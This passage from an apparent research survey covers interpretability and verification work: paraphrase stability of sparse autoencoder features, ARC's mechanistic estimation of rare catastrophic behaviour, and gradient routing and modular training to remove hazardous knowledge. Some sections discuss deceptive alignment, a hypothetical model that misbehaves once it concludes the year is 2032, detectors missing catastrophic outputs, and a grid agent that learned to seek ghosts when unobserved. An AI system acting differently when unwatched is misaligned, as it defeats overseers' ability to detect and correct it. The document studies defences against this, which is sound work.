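Ladner and Althoff also measured how much the 20 strongest features can change within each box. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. An index of 0.37 means two lists of 20 share about 11 features, and 0.13 means about five. The table gives averages across layers for a single synonym and for a full rewrite by a language model.

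| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
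| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures describe the worst points a search could find inside the boxes, not typical paraphrases. In one example, a request about culturing a laboratory sample activated four biology-related features. Ladner and Althoff built a box from versions of the request with small changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point where all four features dropped out of the top eight. An auditor watching for those features would have missed the request at that point, although the point need not match any sentence a person could type.

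Features also should not always stay the same. A useless stand-in that showed the same features for every input would score a perfect 1, and a good stand-in should show different features when the model itself reacts differently to a paraphrase. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, so some of the lost overlap probably comes from the model itself.

### Training stand-ins for verification

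Stand-ins for parts of a model, such as sparse autoencoders, are normally trained to be accurate on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors, which cut the proven bound on its error by about 90%. The number of features active on an ordinary sentence fell from 74 to 14, and accuracy on ordinary sentences dropped slightly.

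Even so, the typical bound was about 50. The boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres, so the proof allows errors about 70 times larger than the changes the paraphrases caused. The size of the dictionary is one likely reason. Before retraining, an average of 8,433 of the 24,576 features could be active somewhere in a box, and each feature whose state is undecided adds some approximation error.

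The retraining also did little to make the features provably stable. Only two or three of the 20 strongest could be proved to stay in the top 20 everywhere in the box. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. The test is cautious because it compares one feature's minimum with the others' maximums, even if no single input produces them together. More features may therefore stay in the top 20 than have been proved to.

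### How features behave under ordinary rewording

Tests on real paraphrases show milder effects. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Common features stayed active after a paraphrase 96% to 99.8% of the time, compared with only 59% to 65% for rare ones. In a larger test on new texts, the figure for rare features was 47%.

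Huang and colleagues define common features as those active on at least half of all inputs. A feature that is active on almost every input will stay active under almost any paraphrase, so the stability of common features offers little reassurance. Features for unusual and dangerous subjects are more likely to be rare.

Rare features often drop out because they barely ranked high enough for the autoencoder to keep them. In one case, a feature ranked last of the 128 kept, and a paraphrase moved it to 155th. Training the autoencoder to rank such features above competing ones raised the figure from 47% to 55%, but the same method didn't help with Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model.

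Features can also miss text that looks like what they are supposed to detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer. People who examined passages that had failed to activate a feature judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals. Wider dictionaries, which researchers use to find more specific features, did worse on average.

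### From one layer to the whole model

Ladner and Althoff's bounds apply to one layer at a time. They built each layer's input box from activations recorded at that layer, but did not prove that the earlier layers always produce activations inside it. To cover the whole model, they propose a chain of contracts in which every possible output of one block must lie inside the next block's input box.

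The boxes are still about five times too small for this in the reported case, layer 6 of GPT-2. A separate test on the same layer, using boxes of equal width in every direction, shows that enlarging the boxes makes the proven error bound much looser. The table gives the median bound.

| Largest change to each activation | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
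| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The special training made the bound worse for the smallest boxes and improved it for the largest, but making the boxes five times wider, from 0.1 to 0.5, still raised the bound by a factor of about 190. Ladner and Althoff suggest spending more computation on each proof or retraining parts of the model itself to be more stable. With retraining, the proof would again apply to a modified model.

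### Verifying an explanation and verifying a model

A proof that an explanation is accurate doesn't show that the model is safe. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, for example, misclassifies long nested lists as flat. A proof that this circuit matches the full model on every input would confirm that the model makes the same error. Conversely, a solver can prove that a whole network meets a requirement without anyone having explained how the network works.

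As with the circuits for image classifiers, an accurate explanation can help verify a model if the remaining error is smaller than the safety margin. Suppose a stand-in replaces a model's 768 final activations, and the weights for a forbidden token and the winning token differ by 0.1 at each one. By the robustness formula above, a lead of 0.2 for the winning token is safe only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0026. If $\delta$ is 50, the lead could shrink by 3,840.

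Without such a bound, failing to find something in a stand-in is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who find no circuit for deception in a stand-in. They can't conclude that the model has none, because two networks can give the same outputs while working differently inside.

Somani's circuit has a similar limitation, even though the proof about it is exact. Every connection is necessary within the circuit, but the full model also has a backup route. If someone deleted both program heads to stop the model from closing quotations, it would still choose the right mark on 98% of the prompts.

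## Estimating behaviour from a network's weights without a proof

A proof must allow for leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation led by Paul Christiano, is trying to avoid that assumption by calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights as accurately as possible. The method works well for wide, shallow networks with random weights. It has worked only on very small trained networks, and it failed on one with 432 weights even after researchers had found a nearly separate part inside it.

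### Three one-in-a-million events

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that causes a catastrophe only if three things go wrong at once, each of which happens on one input in a million. If the three events are independent, their probabilities multiply and the chance of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Someone who could only run the system and watch for a catastrophe would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see one. Someone who knew the structure could roughly estimate the three rates separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

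The saving depends on the events being independent. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three events through a shared cause. Each event's rate rises by only 0.1%, too small a change to detect in three million runs. But the chance of a catastrophe becomes about one in a billion, a billion times the estimate.

ARC gives a smaller example, the circuit "($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because $x_2$ appears in both brackets and the circuit needs only three inputs to be 1.

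Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same point to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while aiming at something else. Deception would come from how neurons interact, so the fact that no single neuron can be deceptive doesn't make the network safe. Winer therefore wants pieces that are simple and can't "conspire", meaning that their contributions to the estimate are uncorrelated. Weak links between two clusters don't guarantee this, because even clusters with no links can fail together if they receive the same input.

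### Deduction instead of samples

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's average behaviour deduced from its weights instead of from sampled runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never rely on unchecked behaviour resembling checked behaviour.

Under this rule, a mechanistic estimator may not generalise from the inputs it has checked to the rest. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a rough analysis of the weights suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 combinations, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator may count only the 100 cases it has checked, so its answer is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation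 exists, but the estimator cannot give the right answer without it.

The rule makes more sense for a network that may behave differently outside tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the wrong president. The testers don't know which details would be convincing, so they could randomise them, but they might still not sample an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If the weights showed that three neurons each check one detail, and that the model behaves badly when all three are active, an estimator could assign a probability to the bad behaviour even if no sampled input produced it.

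Unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be wrong. Leftover errors are treated as independent unless there is a reason not to, so most of them are expected to cancel. If the errors share a cause that nobody has found, the estimate may be far too low, and the calculation may not show it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its estimators against random sampling. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, as long as the estimator receives a short explanation of the particular network. In symbols, the estimator $\mathbb{G}$ must satisfy

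$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\pi$ is the explanation, $c$ is a question about the network, and $x$ is a random input. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over questions. The right side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ sampled runs, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ corresponds to 10,000 runs. The estimator can use about as much computation as those runs would take, and the explanation can be longer than the weights by at most a constant factor.

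Without the question $c$, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The principle prevents this by fixing the explanation before choosing questions at random. For a chess network, $c$ might be a starting position and $x$ the random choices during a game. A table of win rates for every position would be far longer than the weights, so the explanation has to capture something about how the network plays.

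People don't need to understand the explanation, because an algorithm reads it. ARC expects explanations to be about as large as the networks they describe, and possibly just as incomprehensible. Most of the researchers discussed so far want descriptions a person can follow, such as "this neuron detects an opening quotation mark". For ARC, a part of a network is worth identifying if doing so makes the estimate more accurate, even if nobody can say what the part does.

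The principle is compatible with the NP-hardness of verification because it only requires an estimator to match sampling on average. Like sampling, such an estimator can miss a single bad input among billions.

ARC doesn't think an estimator can do much better than sampling in every case. Suppose a network's output depends on only ten yes/no inputs and is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If that figure is a coincidence, no explanation can predict it, and the estimator has to check the combinations one by one. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

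An explanation might also exist that no one can find. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which a program builds the explanation during training by tracking how the weights change. The program can use at most a fixed multiple of the computation used for training. ARC considers even doubling the training computation a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### A stronger conjecture fails

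The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" makes the principle hard to test or to give to AI systems as a well-defined problem. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, hoped to avoid this difficulty with a purely numerical condition. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so its sum over all $N$ grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum of its squared errors stays finite. If so, researchers could have searched for estimators with this property.

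They found such estimators for several problems, including the share of random assignments that satisfy a random logic puzzle similar to 3-SAT. But in December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to one formal version of the conjecture, which a computer check confirmed. Hilton and colleagues now think that the general version is very likely false too. They had spent about a person-year on the problem, which they call a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it.

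They regard the result as only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle. This is reasonable, since matching sampling is easier than always beating it. But the principle still has no fully formal version that an outsider could try to refute.

### Ten weights, then 32

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC studied three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update their neurons after each.

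The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC worked out how to build a perfect version by hand. After it reads both numbers, one neuron holds ReLU($x_1-x_0$) and the other holds ReLU($x_0-x_1$). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which shows that the first number is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. It chooses the second position if the difference between its two scores is positive, and this difference always has the form

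$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four of the regions, ARC could show that the answer is always right. Errors are possible only in the other two, near the line $x_0=x_1$, where the correct answer switches. The network instead switches where $a_0x_0=a_1x_1$, and in these regions $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in 2,048.

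The inputs that the network gets wrong therefore lie in two thin wedges between these lines, on opposite sides of the origin. Each wedge has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is $2\pi$ radians, and the test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about

$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

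The estimate is very close to the measured rate. It took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also counts the surprising facts an explanation relies on. A yes/no fact about the network counts as one bit, and a match to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The total here is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the four safe regions, and 22 for the two close matches. Training plausibly needed at least this much selection to find the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

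Checking every region separately works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands this network.

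### Five neurons out of sixteen

The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for parts with recognisable functions.

Two of the network's 16 neurons receive almost nothing from the other 14. Together they keep track of the largest number so far, ignoring negative numbers. One holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For example, after 3, 1 and 5, they hold 3 and 2. ARC then added to this group three more neurons that receive signals almost entirely from within it. Two of the three each hold the largest number when one recent number is left out, minus the latest number.

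Values like these are useful for the task because the second-largest number is the largest one left when the maximum is removed. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. For each of the ten numbers, the network calculates the maximum of the other nine. It is right 99% of the time.

The five neurons are close to being a module, since they have an identifiable role and depend little on the rest of the network. ARC could write approximate formulas for what each one computes, but it could not turn this knowledge into an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network. The formulas also leave out small errors, which matter more for neurons further along in the calculation.

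Sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little computation. A thousand runs of the trained network take about three million multiplications and typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. Using the hand-built network's 99% as the estimate would be off by nearly four points. The trained network makes almost five times as many errors as the hand-built one, and the five neurons don't account for the difference.

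This makes AlgZoo a direct test of partial modular understanding, and partial understanding wasn't enough to predict accuracy. Someone with a correct description of five neurons can't predict how often the network fails if the failures depend on the other 11, though the description might still help them locate a particular fault.

ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. A method has to work on average over many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. ARC expects success to require combining descriptions of neurons with the case-by-case analysis used for the smaller networks. It also expects that an algorithm would have to do most of this.

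### Random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study plain stacks of layers with random weights. They estimate the average output of one particular network when its inputs are independent and normally distributed.

We can calculate a single neuron's average output from its weights without running it. The ReLU neuron from the start of the report has weights 2 and −1. If its two inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, their weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 2² + (−1)² = 5. The neuron's average output is then $\sqrt{5/(2\pi)}$, or about 0.892. Sampling would take about 17,000 runs to get the typical error down to 0.01.

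The second layer is harder because its inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe them with statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
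2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the weights change the cumulants.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the ReLU with a polynomial and calculate the cumulants of the outputs.
4. Ignore cumulants above a chosen order $K$, apart from a few that matter most.
5. Continue to the last layer and read off the mean.

This method suits wide networks because each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve. With $n$ neurons in each layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

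Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error target $\varepsilon$, the best version of their method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so their method is faster by a factor of $n$, up to constant factors. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

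In those experiments, networks with 256 neurons per layer gave these results:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reached 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to code that nobody had seriously optimised.

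The method had an even greater advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's sum was above 3, and estimated how often it was. They gave the method as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs would take. With that many samples, an event rarer than one in 5,695 will probably not appear, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The method's typical error was still under 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000.

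Such estimates could also be used to train networks. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a program could adjust the weights to make a disaster less likely, even if that disaster never appeared in a sample. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

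In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reported that the center's methods still break down as networks get deeper, and offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The final round, which closed to submissions on 17 October, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

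### Why training makes estimation harder

In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make particular higher-order ones important. For example, suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1 at random and a third neuron computes their product. Each pair is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances may treat all three as independent. It would then estimate the probability that all three equal 1 as 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because the third is always 1 when the other two are.

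Tracking every such relationship is impractical because a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 178 million groups of three and 46 billion groups of four. An explanation of a trained network could list only the groups that matter, but someone has to find them. ARC has made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. The other problems it has solved, such as those in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), have no trained parameters.

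In early tests on small trained language models, competing methods did better. Hilton describes experiments with Gabriel Wu on transformers of one to four layers, in which they tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular rare token. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and computation was limited to about 100,000 runs.

Their best method based on the model's internals split each run's final activations into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs. The method assumed that the two parts are independent, so a thousand runs gave a million combinations to sample from. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that choice. The method used only the last layer, so it was a limited test of how much a network's internals can help.

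Even a good method for trained networks would need a description of the inputs. A formula can describe bell-curve inputs, but a chatbot's inputs are known only through examples. Winer lists a way to handle such real-world distributions among the things ARC still needs.

### A shorter description as the explanation

ARC has suggested that a compressed version of the weights could serve as the explanation. Suppose two layers of a network contain the same million weights. An estimator that treats the layers as independent could make a large error. But a description that lists the weights once, with an instruction to use them twice, is about half as long and shows why the layers aren't independent. ARC hopes this is generally true, so that any structure that could cause an estimator to make a large error also allows a shorter description.

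The problem would then have two parts. The first is to find an estimator that works for networks whose weights can't be compressed, which should behave much like networks with random weights. The second is to compress the trained network as far as possible and apply the estimator to the result. Expanding the compressed description back into the original weights also has to be fast, or the estimator would lose its speed.

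ARC is unsure whether a program could find the compressed description during training without using far more computation than training does. It also no longer thinks the approach works exactly as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function (one that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The weights could then look random even though the function's output had a simple pattern that controlled the rest of the computation. The estimator would then need a compressed description of that output, and compressing the weights wouldn't help.

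### Christiano's case and its critics

Christiano (2026) argues in *Returning to ARC* for the programme as a backup to existing alignment methods. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that those methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single alternative.

The programme depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano considers very likely, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they have found, and he thinks neural networks differ from these cases only in being more complex. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that if training can find a complex behaviour, a similar automatic search can explain it.

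Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to explain trained models automatically, to include models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks this may well be clear within 6 to 12 months. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026).

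AlgZoo is some evidence against the second bet, since training produced a 432-parameter network that researchers failed to explain. The evidence isn't decisive, because the researchers worked largely by hand and the bet is about automatic search. Christiano wrote in August that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". One commenter claimed to have already calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, using unpublished code. The figure matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. An independent calculation would normally differ slightly from a sample, so the method may have sorted the errors in that sample instead of predicting them.

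David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, became sceptical partly because some facts have no explanation. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does. An estimator has to take this fact about the text as given. But if it can also take as given that the model always behaves well when asked, the explanation is useless for detecting deception.

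Christiano replied in 2026 that only facts about outside data can be taken as given, and that ARC wants the simplest set of facts from which the model's performance follows. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a plausible way to decide which facts can be taken as given, but ARC has not tested it yet. Hilton had earlier accepted that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem, since the models that matter learn from real data.

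Another commenter asked what use an unreadable explanation of a chess program would be. Christiano answered that the explanation would never reveal that the program "isn't trying". But the estimated chance of winning would fall in games where the program was not trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever normally makes it win. One could similarly estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something badly wrong.

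That answer holds only if the investigation can recognise the problem. ARC's basic plan uses a detector to label outputs as catastrophic or not, and a model more capable than the detector might produce catastrophic outputs that the detector misses. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would not count those outputs. ARC proposes to explain why the detector normally raises no alarm, and to flag any input on which it raises none for a different reason. This requires the kind of explanation that ARC can't yet produce for a network with 432 weights.

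Some critics see a more basic difficulty. One argued that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether an action serves people's intentions, because that depends on the people, their reasons and the circumstances. Winer accepts that ARC needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour from somewhere. Christiano has ideas about how to refer to things nobody can define precisely, but calls these ideas "far from a complete story".

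## Finding and removing unwanted behaviour through internal structure

Developers can train a network so that its knowledge of a chosen subject collects in known weights, then delete those weights. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as never training on the subject. Finding a problem nobody has specified inside a finished model is harder. Internal tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours, but methods that take fewer resources have usually done as well or better. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no problem, unless the auditors know how often such a search would find one that was there.

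### Confining what a network learns

For each training example, a program calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Any weight can change on any example, so knowledge of one subject usually spreads through the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls this by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A value of 1 lets an adjustment through and 0 blocks it. The whole network still makes the prediction, but only the unblocked parts learn from the example.

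Suppose a model's output is $(c+v)x$, both weights start at 0, and the correct output on virology examples is 1 when $x=1$. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so the model still outputs 0.5 after $v$ is deleted. If a mask blocks changes to $c$ on these examples, $v$ rises to 1, and deleting it reduces the output to 0.

The labels don't have to be complete. Once $v$ is 1, an unlabelled virology example produces no error, so it changes neither weight. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and they think it explains why their method worked well despite missing labels.

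They first tried the method on a 28-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They added neurons, confined learning about forests and trees to them, and deleted them after training. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of the model's ability to write about forests than data filtering, which is training a new model without the labelled stories. But it also made the model worse at other stories. When every forest story had a label, filtering held up best against retraining on forest stories. After adjusting for the general damage to the model, the new method did no better than RMU, a standard technique that corrupts a finished model's representation of a subject.

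Cloud and colleagues confined a 0.7-billion-parameter model's learning about 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of its first eight layers. They then deleted these neurons, repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two examples. The table shows how much the prediction error rose above its original level.

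| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology texts from a hazardous-knowledge benchmark | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| The same texts, ignoring the 20 tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The deletion alone hurt the model's predictions more on ordinary text than on biology texts. After the repair and retraining, the model typically gave the right token about 17% less probability than before in the biology texts and 3% less in ordinary text. The effect clearly extended beyond the 20 tokens, but it was modest. An attack that uses only two examples is also very weak.

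### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that does less damage. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.

1. On articles labelled as biology, training changes only the reserved weights.
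2. On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are off, so the model learns to work without them.
3. On the remaining articles, which may contain some unlabelled biology, training proceeds normally.
4. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

The model lost as much general ability as an ordinary model would if trained with 5% less computation. It also predicted biology text less well than a model trained without any biology articles. It did worse even than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, probably because articles on other subjects contain some biology.

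Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| How they removed biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out related subjects as well | 350 | 92 million |
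| Reserved weights, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The knowledge came back in every case, so removal only makes recovery harder. The model's slightly weaker general ability may also explain part of the small advantage over leaving out biology articles.

A separate test measured how much the weights that remained after deletion had learned from unlabelled text. A 64-million-parameter model was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. From those tokens, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these are all tiny models.

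### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that gives each subject its own module. A developer can then give a vetted laboratory access to the virology module and withhold it from everyone else. The main test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

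Each layer has a large group of general neurons and four modules, each a tenth of that group's size. On virology text, the general neurons and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module on this text, but updates the general weights only half the time. Updating the general weights improves the model's performance on virology but leaves virology less cleanly separated from them. On a fifth of the general text, training also switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

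On the scale used by Roland and colleagues, a model that scores 0.6 on some kind of text predicts it as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and a filtered model scored 0.65.

A model that has never read a labelled deadline story still scores 0.65, presumably because predicting a story mostly takes general English. Removal therefore leaves a model with whatever it can work out about the subject from everything else it knows. For a dangerous subject, that may still be too much. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons.

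GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half the training data had no labels. The 800-million-parameter model then scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated the unlabelled virology as general text. With full labels, GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens, a smaller share of the training data for larger models. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million biology tokens to restore their much smaller model completely.

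A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. It trains the general model without the four subjects, then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each one. Most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a subject out of the general weights, however developers do it. However, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on, unlike GRAM's modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

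GRAM's modules have clear functions because labels determine what each one does. The clusters that Golechha and colleagues produced without labels had smaller circuits but were no more specialised. GRAM's virology module can be deleted because the general neurons work without it. However, the module still needs those neurons to do virology, so a proof about the module can't leave them out.

Deleting part of a model provides evidence only about that part. The remaining weights may still perform the same function, as the backup route does in Somani's model, so only further tests can show what the model can still do. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is.

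### Removing a goal

Cloud and colleagues also removed a behaviour from an agent that moves around a 5 × 5 grid. The agent should go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training program can only sometimes identify which one the agent reached, and the agent can detect when it can. When Cloud and colleagues simply penalised the agent for reaching a ghost they could identify, it learned to avoid identifiable ghosts and to seek out nearby ones that it could reach unobserved.

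They then gave the agent two groups of neurons. When the program could identify the outcome, reaching a diamond changed only the first group, and reaching a ghost changed only the second. After training, they used only the first group. With 5% oversight, the agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

Soligo and colleagues' navigation modules each controlled a direction of movement, whereas these modules correspond to goals, which is closer to what is needed for alignment. But the method only works if some examples of the bad goal are labelled and the agent still behaves sensibly without the deleted part. Both conditions are easy to meet in a grid with two destinations, but it may not be possible to meet either for deception in a language model.

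### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Most models were trained without reserved weights, so anyone who wants to change them has to find the right place afterwards. One popular method, causal tracing, corrupts the model's representation of a question until the model answers wrongly, then puts back one internal activation at a time to see which ones restore the correct answer. The layers this method points to seem like the natural ones to edit.

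*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that how well an edit to a stored fact worked was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact. Two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, worked well in early-to-middle layers even when tracing suggested that the model stored the fact elsewhere. The result held across several models, datasets, editing methods and ways of locating facts.

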